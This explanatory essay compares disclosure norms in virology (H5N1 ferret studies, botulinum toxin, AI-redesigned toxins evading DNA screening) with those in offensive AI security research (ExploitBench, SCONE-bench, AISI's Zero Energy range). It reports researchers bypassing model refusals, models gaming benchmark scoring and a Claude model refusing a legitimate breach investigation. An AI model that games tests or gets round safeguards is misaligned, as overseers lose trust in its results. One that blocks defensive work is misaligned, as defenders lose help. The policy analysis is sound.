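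Two research groups with US government funding found that H5N1 bird flu could become able to spread through the air between mammals. Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands altered the virus so that it spread this way between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people in flu experiments. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who runs laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment. Fouchier presented his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and sent a paper to *Science*, while Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

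The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both papers. Epstein (2025) explains in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board could only advise, because it had no legal power over publication. In December 2011 it unanimously recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board thought that the risk of misuse outweighed the likely benefits for vaccines, treatments and bird monitoring. It worried less, at least initially, about accidents in laboratories that tried to repeat the work.

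The board was judging very uncertain quantities. Even the 59% death rate was in dispute, because doctors tend to test only people who are seriously ill. If ten mild infections had gone uncounted for every confirmed case, the true rate would have been about 5%. That is still twice the 2.5% rate of the 1918 flu, which killed at least 50 million people, so the virus would have been dangerous even if the 59% figure was a large overestimate.

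The chance of misuse was much harder to estimate. Suppose publishing the details raised the chance of a deliberate pandemic with 50 million deaths by one in a million, which is an expected loss of 50 lives. Suppose it also raised the chance of stopping an equally deadly natural pandemic by two in a million, which is an expected gain of 100 lives. Publication would then be worthwhile, but it would be harmful if the two probabilities were swapped. Nobody could estimate them that precisely, so experts could agree on all the known facts and still vote differently.

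Asking for redaction first was a reasonable response to this uncertainty, because the journals could publish the missing details later but could not make them secret again once published.

### Why the board changed its mind

In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to pause this kind of research for 60 days. The pause lasted about a year.

In February, the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together 22 people in Geneva, mostly flu researchers and health officials. They favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, during which officials could explain the work to the public and review laboratory safety. They argued mainly that health agencies needed to know which mutations to look for in birds. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) points out that all of the mutations in Fouchier's virus already existed in natural flu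 strains, though not together in one strain.

The NSABB met again at the end of March to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's. The board no longer thought the papers would immediately enable misuse, and it had heard new evidence that the details could help with surveillance. Fouchier had also clarified that ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died, which early press reports had not conveyed. Both papers appeared within three months.

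The board's options had changed as well as the evidence. In December, it expected approved researchers to get the missing details, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. By March, it was clear that nobody could arrange this in time, so the board had to choose between publishing the details in full and sharing them with almost no one. A member who liked vetted sharing best and total secrecy least would have switched to full publication without changing their view of the risk. The two votes are therefore weaker evidence than they might seem that the board had misjudged the danger.

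### Why nobody could arrange vetted access

*Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* reports that the NSABB's chair had stressed that the board did not want to keep the details from anyone with a legitimate need to know. Sharing them only with those people, as a compromise, required someone to decide who qualified, hold the documents and punish leaks, but no organisation had the authority to do this across many countries.

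Health officials in countries where H5N1 was circulating had a strong claim to the details. Some of these countries had supplied virus samples to international researchers and expected to share in the results, so a system for sharing them run by the US government would have caused resentment. Export rules often exempt research intended for open publication, so withholding the details from publication could also have made it harder to send them abroad legally. The Dutch government applied export controls to Fouchier's work.

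A large group of readers is also less likely to keep a secret. If each reader independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking a document, the chance of a leak is about 10% with 20 readers and about 92% with 500. Sharing the flu details for worldwide surveillance would have required hundreds of readers to keep them secret for years. The PHP embargo, which involved close to 100 vendors, leaked within weeks.

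### A toxin that was less dangerous than it seemed

In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not seem to neutralise. They asked their journal to let them publish without the genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because there was no treatment. The reasoning was the same as in coordinated disclosure, where researchers withhold details of a software flaw until a fix is available.

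But researchers needed the sequence to develop a treatment, and Lewis and colleagues argue that withholding it severely limited how many groups could work on one. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacteria, their results contradicted both original claims. The toxin was less distinct from known types than the first papers had suggested, and an existing antitoxin worked against it. Researchers later released the sequence.

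The secrecy had therefore kept others from finding the mistake, and for a time the public record described a more frightening toxin than the one that existed. A company that announces a critical flaw without details runs the same risk, because outsiders can't check whether it has overrated the flaw. Keim, in a commentary quoted by Lewis and colleagues, adds that it is unethical to delay rival researchers for personal or commercial reasons. Readers usually can't tell whether a researcher has withheld something for safety or for advantage.

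The botulinum researchers could have reduced the harm by sending samples to one or two independent laboratories before announcing that no antitoxin worked. This would have tested the claim without putting the sequence in a public database.

### Redesigned toxins and tiered access

A more recent study set up the kind of vetted access that had failed in 2012. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for toxins and dangerous viruses. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, showed that AI design tools could rewrite harmful proteins so that the software missed them. They worked only on computers and did not make the toxins.

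Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how a team led by the company copied the way security researchers handle zero-days. The team worked in confidence with DNA companies and biosecurity organisations for ten months to improve their screening software. It published in *Science* in October 2025, once the improvements were in wide use.

Anyone can read the paper, but some of the data and code are available only through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva. The arrangement works like this:

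1. The team sorted the material into tiers by how much harm it could do, from low-risk summaries to sensitive data and working software.
2. A researcher who wants access tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do.
3. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the request is legitimate.
4. Approved researchers sign an agreement, including a promise not to pass the material on.

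IBBIS can release material to everyone if the risk falls. Microsoft has given IBBIS an endowment to pay for the system permanently, and another organisation will take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal formally accepted tiered access as a way to manage such a risk.

The arrangement was easier than the one for flu. The team had many months to plan it, and the DNA companies, which needed the details most urgently, already had them. Later readers are mainly researchers who want to check or extend the work, and they can wait for a committee's decision.

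Tiered access still makes independent criticism harder. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the improved software could recognise redesigned proteins from short pieces of their DNA. Two of four tools did so reliably without further changes, and upgrades improved the other two. The paper's authors came from IBBIS, Microsoft and several organisations that make or use screening software, and the data are again available only through IBBIS. A critic who wants the data therefore needs permission from an organisation that helped to produce the result. Access decisions would be more convincing if a committee with no ties to the research made them.

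Access rules can also disadvantage scientists doing legitimate work at little-known institutions. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends that developers base access tiers on risk but also provide equitable access. Fairness was already a problem in 2012, when some of the countries with the most at stake were not among those that would have run the proposed access system.

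### Deciding before the experiment

The flu dispute showed that the end of a project is a bad time to start asking whether to publish the results. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that there was no precedent for withholding publicly funded results at that stage. The United States then began to make this decision earlier. On 29 March 2012, the White House issued a policy on dual-use research, which people could use for good or harm (Holtcamp, 2012, *One Study, Two Paths*). The policy required agencies to review certain work with 15 dangerous agents before funding it.

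A 2013 framework for H5N1 went further by allowing funding for certain flu experiments only if, among other conditions, researchers expected to share the results broadly. In effect, the government would not pay for work whose results would be too dangerous to publish. This is a sensible rule for public funders, though it gives researchers a reason to play down the risks when they apply.

In July 2026, the United States Government (2026) replaced its earlier rules with the *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which it defines as work that could cause serious harm to society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment. A single independent body reviews borderline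 proposals, and agencies may fund them only if that body finds they fall outside the ban. The 2011 flu experiments would probably not get federal funding today.

The new policy adds little about publication. It requires researchers to describe their precautions if a journal asks, and suggests that editors consider stricter review for borderline papers. It does not prohibit purely computational work, such as designing a protein with AI, unless a country, institution or person on a US list of concern is involved. A study like the one by Wittmann and colleagues could therefore still go ahead.

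Agencies had until 17 November 2026 to issue guidance, and research institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review groups. An earlier suspension of potentially dangerous work stays in force until the new system is ready. The ban does not cover privately funded research, but institutions that receive federal money must report such work. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad categories would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

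AI companies could borrow the idea of deciding early what to publish, without banning anything. Before testing a model on unfixed flaws, a team could settle what it will publish if the model succeeds and if it fails. That would make it harder to publish only the impressive results.

### Data, ideas and attention

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided information hazards, the risks of spreading true information, into several types. Three of them appear in the flu dispute. *Types of information hazards* summarises them:

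- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details.
- An attention hazard comes from drawing notice to information, even if it is already known.

The NSABB's redactions could address only the data hazard. After the Malta conference, it was public knowledge that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, and any skilled group could take that as encouragement to try. Press coverage then added an attention hazard, especially after Fouchier called his creation "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Lewis and colleagues warn that a loud argument over whether to publish can reveal to attackers which methods experts fear most.

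Attention hazards are difficult to prove because attackers rarely explain where they got their ideas, but there is some historical evidence. Lewis and colleagues cite accounts that al-Qaeda started a biological weapons programme because of American concern about bioterrorism, and that Japan started one before the Second World War after other powers publicly renounced such weapons.

The same distinctions apply to reports on AI hacking. A finished exploit is a data hazard. The discovery that a model can turn a published fix into an exploit within hours is an idea hazard. Naming a product with an unfixed flaw creates an attention hazard, and Chainguard's account of finding the PHP flaw after a vague warning may be an example. But attackers already know that software has flaws and that AI can find them, so repeating this in general terms probably adds little risk.

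Publishing dangerous results can also help defenders. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice. Because mousepox is related to smallpox, some experts thought they should not have published. Others credited the paper with showing that vaccines alone might not be enough against smallpox and with prompting work on drugs. The Australian government favoured publication partly because the paper might stop another group from making the same mistake with a contagious virus.

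### When a weakness has no patch

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned AI researchers against copying their publication rules from computer security. Many researchers were using arguments from that field to defend the release of text-generating models. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that publishing a software flaw often helps defenders for reasons that may not hold elsewhere. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers can install it automatically.

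Biological weaknesses are often hard to fix. Decades of research have not produced a vaccine against HIV, for example, so a better understanding of a virus may help an attacker without giving defenders a cure. Even a good vaccine has to reach millions of people one by one. Shevlane and Dafoe found the same problem with physical locks. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system.

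The effect of publishing also depends on who the attackers are. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps those in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the information but not to discover it. A top intelligence agency may already know about a flaw, and a complete beginner may not understand the description. A ready-made exploit widens the zone because beginners can use it too. An AI model can also widen it by turning a description into an exploit for someone who could not write one. Publication may matter less to people with access to an even better model, because they can use it to find the flaw themselves.

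Researchers disagree about how much it matters that information is already available. Lewis and colleagues consider information very hazardous only if it adds a lot to what people can easily find. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this consideration from decisions about new research, because if every author reasons that their paper adds only a little, the field may publish a complete method in small steps. They suggest asking which decision one would want the whole field to adopt. The first approach suits a single flaw that is already public, but the second is better for a series of papers that each make an attack tool slightly more capable.

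### Software and viruses point by point

The table compares a typical software flaw and a more transmissible virus with a general AI attack method, such as a scaffold that finds and exploits new flaws.

| | Software flaw | More transmissible virus | AI attack method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of repair | Often weeks, plus time to install the fix | Often years, if a vaccine is possible | No single fix |
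| Skill and materials | A computer; little skill with a finished exploit | A laboratory, equipment and practical experience | A capable model and money to run it |
| Ease of copying | Instant | Instant for the instructions, slow for making the virus | Instant |
| Able attackers | Many | Few | Many, if they can get the model |
| Independent rediscovery | Increasingly likely | Less likely, but possible | Likely |

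The largest difference is what an attacker needs besides information. Lewis and colleagues note that one person could exploit a flaw in banking software, while biological attacks may also require money, equipment and skills that people learn only by practice. Controls on materials can therefore make up for some leaked information. But these controls have gaps. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that the new American screening rules apply only to federally funded science.

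The likelihood of rediscovery is less clear-cut than the table suggests. The Fouchier and Kawaoka groups reached similar results at about the same time, and critics of the mousepox study thought its outcome had been predictable. Lewis and colleagues advise caution where many unskilled attackers are a threat, even with information that experts could easily rediscover. That advice supports waiting periods like Project Zero's 30 days after a fix.

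The possible harm also differs in scale. A virus can keep spreading after the attacker has stopped, and nobody can undo the deaths it causes. Some malicious programs also spread by themselves, but defenders can disconnect machines and rebuild them. A rule that accepts some risk in exchange for faster repairs may therefore be right for most software flaws but reckless for a pandemic virus.

Whether defenders can repair a weakness everywhere matters more than which field it belongs to. The DNA-screening weakness was a biological risk, but the defence was software that a small number of organisations could update, so publication after a fix worked fairly well. That fix may not last. Wittmann and colleagues warn that better design tools could defeat any software that relies on similarity to known sequences. By contrast, software in an old medical device that nobody can update is more like the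 master-key system.

### Which exploit results expire

An exploit for a single flaw loses value as people install the fix. Suppose it works on a million computers, and each month owners update half of those still vulnerable. After six months, about 16,000 remain vulnerable. Publishing the exploit then is much less dangerous than publishing it on the first day, although nobody may ever update some of those machines.

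A scaffold that finds new flaws doesn't expire in this way. If it finds one new exploitable flaw in the same program each month, all million computers become vulnerable again each time. In this respect it is closer to a laboratory method that works on many viruses than to a single software flaw. The same is true of a technique for getting past a browser's sandbox if it works with many different flaws. Defenders may be able to block the technique, but they might have to redesign part of the browser.

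The comparison with virology fails because maintainers can use the same scaffold to repair their software. When the scaffold finds a flaw, it gives them most of what they need to fix it, whereas a method for making flu more transmissible doesn't produce a vaccine. If maintainers first fix every flaw the scaffold can find in a program, it becomes useless against that program until someone changes the code. Releasing the scaffold to maintainers some months before everyone else could therefore help, provided they have time to deal with the reports.

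Withholding a scaffold may protect people for only a short time, because better models seem to need less help from one. An attacker without a strong model is somewhat like a would-be bioterrorist without a laboratory, and limits on access to models work a little like controls on dangerous materials. But some models, unlike laboratories, can be downloaded. In July 2026, the open-weight model Kimi K3 was still well behind the leading models at writing exploits. Once a freely available model can match them, a published scaffold will help many more attackers, and a secret one will be easier to replace.

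## What offensive AI research releases and what it holds back

Many academics have already had to decide whether to release a scaffold that attacks computers. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025, since updated) examined how 54 papers on autonomous hacking agents dealt with the risk of misuse.

### An audit of 54 papers

Happe and Cito started with 215 results from Scopus, a database of academic publications, and kept 35. Many papers in this field appear only as preprints, so they also screened 186 papers that cite either of two early, influential ones, and kept another 19. They required each paper to present a new agent that uses a language model to carry out attacks, and to report results from running it. They left out benchmarks, other tests of model capability and programs that only generate exploits. Their figures therefore don't cover ExploitBench, ExploitGym or AI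 companies' reports on their own models.

They scored each paper on 11 points, drawn from conference rules and the Menlo Report, a 2012 statement of ethical principles for computer research. Happe scored all the papers, two AI models scored them again with the same instructions, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement. One or both of the researchers had co-written five of the 54 papers.

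In 31 papers (57%), the researchers acknowledged that their work was dual-use. Only eight papers (15%) reported a concrete countermeasure. Happe and Cito counted three kinds: reporting a software flaw or a way around a model's safeguards, restricting access to the tool, and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. If general security advice is included, the share rises to about a third. By contrast, 49 papers (91%) described precautions such as isolating the test network, which prevent accidents in the laboratory but don't stop anyone from using the tool elsewhere.

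| Release | Papers |
|---|---|
| Code is public | 21 (39%) |
| No code, but the paper prints the prompts used for attacks | 6 (11%) |
| Withheld or restricted for security reasons | 4 (7%) |
| Not stated | 23 (43%) |

The 15% figure depends heavily on how one treats the 23 papers that don't mention release. Half of the eight papers with a countermeasure count only because the researchers withheld or restricted their material. If the researchers behind the 23 papers had also withheld theirs for safety, 31 papers would have a countermeasure, the same number that acknowledged dual use. Some researchers probably had other reasons, such as commercial plans or no time to tidy the code, but they could have stated the reason in one sentence.

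In nine papers (17%), researchers got around a model's refusals, and none of the papers mentioned telling the company that made the model. The only paper that reported a new software flaw also reported disclosing it. Researchers seem to treat a bypass as part of the set-up, although it may work for anyone using the same model.

### What conferences ask for

Six leading security conferences had ethics rules for authors in 2026, and all six reserved the right to reject papers that didn't comply. The table summarises Happe and Cito's comparison.

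| Item | Required by | Conditional or encouraged at |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ethics section | USENIX Security, IEEE S&P | CCS, NDSS |
| Analysis of who could gain or lose | USENIX Security | CCS |
| Weighing of benefits and harms | USENIX Security, EuroS&P, NDSS | IEEE S&P, CCS |
| Steps to reduce harm | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P, CCS, NDSS |
| Discussion of misuse | None | USENIX Security, CCS |
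| Disclosure of ethics-board review | None | USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, CCS, NDSS |
| Coordinated disclosure of flaws | None | USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, CCS, NDSS |

The sixth conference, AsiaCCS, has only a sentence or two on ethics and requires none of these items. USENIX Security is the strictest because it requires authors to list even the risks they offer no way to reduce.

Most of the 54 papers would have failed the stricter rules. Only 20 have a separate ethics section, and only four weigh harms against benefits and explain the decision to go ahead. Most of the papers predate the rules, so this doesn't show that researchers are ignoring the rules. But Happe and Cito doubt the rules will change much, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing possible harms. An agent that uses known attacks in an isolated laboratory usually doesn't trigger an ethics review or coordinated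 disclosure.

Other rules encourage release. The ExploitBench preprint by Lee and Brumley still contains, under the heading "Open Science", instructions for authors to list everything a reader needs to evaluate the work and to justify anything they can't share. Happe and Cito's table has no item specifically about justifying the release of an attack tool. A researcher who publishes everything may therefore have less to explain than one who holds something back.

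### The secret prompts of 2024

An early dispute shows the downside of withholding material. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* ("one-day" is another term for N-day), Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) reported that an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4 had exploited 87% of 15 publicly known flaws. That is 13 flaws, with a 95% interval of about 60% to 98%. They withheld their prompts, and Happe and Cito list their paper as one of four that held material back for security reasons.

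The security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, objected that readers could not assess the result. He pointed out that most of the flaws were familiar types of web software flaw. According to ITPro's *AI’s use as a hacking tool has been overhyped*, the agent also had access to search results, so it may have found and copied published exploits instead of working out each attack from a description of the flaw. Transcripts of the runs would have shown which it did, but the prompts alone would not.

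Later models can do this kind of work. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security fixes for Firefox, and without human help it built eight exploits that ran code. For comparison, a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant found that 16 of 25 N-days had taken a month or more to exploit. Rohlf's title is therefore out of date, but his objection to the evidence still stands, because the success of a 2026 model doesn't show what GPT-4 did in 2024.

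The old prompts have also lost most of their value to attackers. By June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues could solve a whole set of hacking challenges with prompts that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge. Anyone measuring progress since 2024 still needs the original prompts to repeat the test.

### Three recent choices

Lee and Brumley released ExploitBench's code, test environments and prompt, along with the transcripts of all the public models. The transcripts include failed runs and runs in which a model gamed the scoring, according to the dataset's description on AlphaNeural. They did not release the transcripts of Mythos Preview and do not explain why in their preprint.

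One likely reason is that those transcripts contain new exploits. Brumley wrote for Bugcrowd, a security company where he works, that the model had exploited one flaw that had no public exploit. For another, he wrote, it had produced the first exploit that worked on standard PC processors. Patches exist for both flaws, but the transcripts could still help attackers break into unpatched systems.

As a partial substitute, Lee read the Mythos Preview transcripts one by one. The Decoder reports that he concluded the model works like a "fairly competent" browser security researcher. His expert judgment is useful, but readers can't check it.

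Brumley's post also shows why released transcripts matter. He writes that GPT-5.5 got past V8's sandbox for around 50% of the flaws, but the preprint reports two of 41 in the main setting. When the scaffold nudged it, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox on 22 of the 41, so Brumley may have confused the two levels. Anyone can check this against GPT-5.5's transcripts, but few people could have caught such a mistake about Mythos Preview.

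SCONE-bench, the test of theft from smart contracts, is more open. Xiao, Killian and colleagues released the original benchmark of 405 contracts, and in May 2026 Cheng and colleagues announced the release of its scaffold and dataset. Xiao and colleagues acknowledged that thieves could use the benchmark, but argued that thieves already had strong financial reasons to build such tools and that releasing one would let developers test their contracts first.

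Their own figures suggest this argument was weaker in 2025 than it sounds. In October 2025, they ran GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. The runs cost $3,476 and found two flaws worth $3,694 in total, for a profit of $218. A thief who had to spend several days building the scaffold might not have bothered, but one with a free scaffold would have come out slightly ahead. As models improve and profits rise, more thieves will find it worthwhile to build their own, and a public scaffold will make less difference.

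Xiao and colleagues also published exploit code for both flaws, which by then could do little more harm to the original contracts. A volunteer had rescued all the money at risk in one. A thief had taken about $1,000 from the other, four days after the AI agent found the flaw and before the researchers could find a way to contact the contract's developer. The code could still help attackers exploit other contracts with the same flaws.

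Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) had to withhold much more in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* because some of the flaws they used had no fix. They tested seven AI systems in five software environments with no public solutions. Each environment included some tasks that involved exploiting the software and others that involved repairing it. An automatic test scored each attempt from 0 to 1.

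| Environment | Average attack score | Average repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| D0 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| D1 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

The main finding is that neither attack nor repair had a consistent advantage. Repair scores were higher in two environments and attack scores in three, although the two kinds of task had different rules for success. Results on 209 public flaws were also mixed. GPT-5.5 exploited 201 and repaired 178. GPT-5.3-Codex repaired more than it exploited, 175 compared with 161, but that difference could be due to chance.

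After a defending model blocked the original exploit, at least one other exploit still worked in 92 of 524 checks (18%), though some of these checks were on unfinished repairs.

Heldt and colleagues released anonymised scores, the scripts that produce their tables and a list of hashes. They withheld the targets, exploit instructions, fixes and transcripts, as well as the types of flaw in the nonpublic environments. Withholding this material protects the software's users and keeps the answers out of future models' training data. Other researchers can request controlled access, and the team promises to help them reproduce the study.

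Readers can therefore recalculate every average but can't tell whether the tests were fair. This matters most in environments C and D0, where every repair in the comparison scored zero. The models may have failed to repair the software, or the tests may have rejected good repairs. The second explanation is plausible because the team discarded some results over errors in its tests. Once fixes are out, the team could release the tests so that others can check them.

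### Item by item

These three teams made separate decisions about different kinds of material. For each item, researchers can ask how much releasing it would help others check the work, what it would give attackers that they don't already have, and whether the danger is temporary.

Scores for each task are the easiest to release. They let readers check the totals and see whether a few tasks account for most of the result. Attackers learn roughly how often an attack works, but not where the vulnerabilities are. If a target has no fix, the researchers can replace its name with a letter, as Heldt and colleagues did.

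A list of tasks shows whether the flaws were old, easy or already explained online. Rohlf could criticise the choice of flaws in the 2024 study because he knew what they were. Publicly disclosed flaws also let outsiders test a company's claims. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes tests of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on flaws that Anthropic had publicised and maintainers had fixed. Vidoc concluded that public models already had the main abilities but could not yet use them reliably.

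A list of fixed flaws gives attackers little that they couldn't find in the public CVE catalogue. A complete test environment with automatic scoring is more useful to them, because they can also use it to train a model. Lee and Brumley recommend ExploitBench's scoring for training, and Bugcrowd sells training environments to AI companies. Someone could use a public environment to make an open-weight model better at writing exploits, and those skills would remain useful after everyone had fixed the original flaws. But most attackers lack the money and expertise for such training.

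Prompts show how much help the model received. ExploitBench's prompt mostly explains the tools and scoring, so it offers attackers very little. Prompts also tend to become less valuable as models need less guidance. But if a prompt defeats a model's safeguards, researchers should report it to the model's developer before publishing it.

Releasing the scaffold lets readers test how much of the score came from the model. But a scaffold can become more dangerous after its release because users can run it with a better model. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* gives the example of Cochise, a hacking agent that Happe and Cito built and released. Its reported success improved by a factor of 16 to 25 with newer models. Happe and Cito audited 54 papers, and only two warned that future models would make their tools easier to abuse.

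Attackers use public scaffolds. The same paper cites a July 2026 report of an attack on Thailand's finance ministry that used an open-source one. Coordinated disclosure doesn't solve this, because a general attack tool has no single flaw for a maintainer to fix. However, a plain scaffold that only passes commands to a model adds little to the coding tools anyone can download, so researchers can often publish a plain scaffold for comparing models and restrict a specialised one.

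Transcripts are the best evidence of how a model succeeded. Milner and colleagues needed them to tell real attacks from flags that a model had merely come across. But a transcript of a successful attack usually contains the exploit, so withholding the exploit is pointless if the transcript is published. Other developers can also train weaker models on successful transcripts, a danger that remains after a fix is released. Transcripts of failed runs are safer, although they may contain a half-finished exploit.

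Exploit code lets another expert confirm a result directly. It gives attackers little if a good exploit is already public. Otherwise, it may save them weeks of work, though it becomes less useful to them as people install the fix.

The identity of an unfixed target is the most dangerous item, so until a fix exists, researchers can publish a hash commitment instead.

### One report, seven decisions

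Suppose a university group builds a specialised scaffold and tests two models on 50 flaws in a popular PDF reader. Forty-five have had fixes for over a year. The group found the other five with the scaffold, and the maker hasn't fixed them yet. The models exploit two of the new flaws and 20 of the old ones, 12 of which already had public exploits.

| Item | What a checker gains | What an attacker gains | Does the danger pass? | Decision |
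|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | Can recalculate the totals and compare old flaws with new | Almost nothing | There is little to begin with | Publish for all 50, with letters for the new flaws |
| Task list | Can judge how hard the flaws were | Little from the 45 old flaws | For the new flaws, mostly once users update | Publish the 45 now and the five after a fix |
| Prompts | Can see what hints the models received | Little, unless a prompt defeats safeguards | Usually, as models improve | Publish, but report any bypass to the model's developer first |
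| Scaffold | Can separate its effect from the model's | A tool that finds new flaws | No, and better models make it worse | Publish a plain version and restrict the specialised one |
| Transcripts | Can see how each model succeeded or failed | Exploits and methods, some of them new | Only partly | Publish runs on the 12 flaws with public exploits, and failed runs on old flaws after a check; restrict the rest |
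| Exploit code | Can run it and confirm the result | Little for the 12 flaws, a lot for the other ten | Mostly, as users update | Publish for the 12 and restrict the rest |
| Unfixed targets | Can confirm the five discoveries | The location of five new flaws | Mostly, once users update | Tell the maker, publish hashes, and give details after a fix |

Even with these restrictions, readers would have complete scores, 90% of the task list and a way to rerun much of the comparison. If the group instead withheld the report as "too dangerous to release", readers would lose all of this, while attackers would be hardly any worse off.

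### Does withholding favour large laboratories?

Restrictions give a few organisations a lot of power. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) objects that Anthropic alone decides which critical systems get protection first, while people who depend on the others have no say. Safeguards can also hinder defenders. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* describes how Hugging Face wanted to use Claude Opus to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents, but the model refused, and Hugging Face had to switch to an open-weight model.

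Secrecy can also defeat the purpose of the research. In 39 of the 54 papers that Happe and Cito audited, the researchers justified their work by citing the shortage of security testers or the need to make testing more widely available. A large company can build its own scaffold, but a small hospital can't, so withholding a good one hurts the hospital more. Publishing it would help the hospital only if someone there had time to run it and fix what it found, while attackers could use it immediately. Giving vetted security firms access to the scaffold so they can test on behalf of small organisations would probably help the hospital more than publishing it.

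Releasing all the code wouldn't let small research groups repeat tests as easily as large laboratories can, either. ExploitBench's code is public, but repeating the main test of Mythos Preview would cost about $25,000 and require access to the model. Reading the transcripts would take only the researchers' time. Small groups therefore lose most when a laboratory withholds transcripts, which are often the hardest items to publish safely. A laboratory that can't publish them should show them to outside researchers, including its critics, and let someone without a stake in the result choose who gets access.

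## From a test score to a judgment about risk

Readers who have the scores, the task list and the transcripts still have to work out what a result means outside the test. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had taken over the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help. Within two days, the result led to a government warning and headlines.

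### A network with no planted way in

Zero Energy simulates the IT network of a made-up company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, reviewed the design. In earlier ranges such as The Last Ones, AISI deliberately left a weak route for models to find, but in Zero Energy a model has to discover a weakness that the designers did not put there.

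AISI tested three OpenAI models. The times and costs below come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Every completed Astra run succeeded, so these costs don't obscure spending on failed attempts, as some cost-per-success figures do. Twelve successes in a row are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%, which would still be alarming.

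GPT-5.6 Sol's score of zero applies only to the time and tokens that AISI allowed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a news article that fully describes the test's limits, notes that AISI thinks the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

AISI also saw both Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. This may partly reflect the ranges' new design, since a model that can follow a planted route has less need to do original research.

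### What the test conditions rule out

AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network had automated defences, but no security team watched it. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold inside a company.

| Condition | Conclusion it blocks | Conclusion that survives |
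|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | Any customer could do this with the public model | Someone who stole the model or defeated its safeguards might be able to |
| No security team | The attack would go unnoticed in a real company | The automated defences did not stop it |
| Unintended internal access | The models can break in from the internet | They can get from a foothold to control of this network |
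| Small network without cloud systems or real users | The models would succeed this often against a typical company | They succeeded against one network that follows many standard defensive practices |
| Only OpenAI's models tested | OpenAI's models are the best at this | Both Astra models were much better than GPT-5.6 Sol |

The comparison in the last row is the most reliable result, because all three models faced the same network. GPT-5.6 Sol also started with the foothold and failed, so the foothold alone can't explain Astra's success. But these runs don't show whether Astra would have succeeded without it. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

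The lack of a security team matters more for some attacks than others. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours, which would give an attentive team time to notice and respond. A company whose staff check alerts only on weekdays might not notice until the attack was over.

Some conditions made the task harder. The models had no internet access, so they could not look anything up or download tools, and a small network offers fewer ways in. Thesis9 quotes AISI's description of the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is right for the models' ability, but an attack on a real company could still be less likely to succeed, because the company might have defenders and no misconfiguration.

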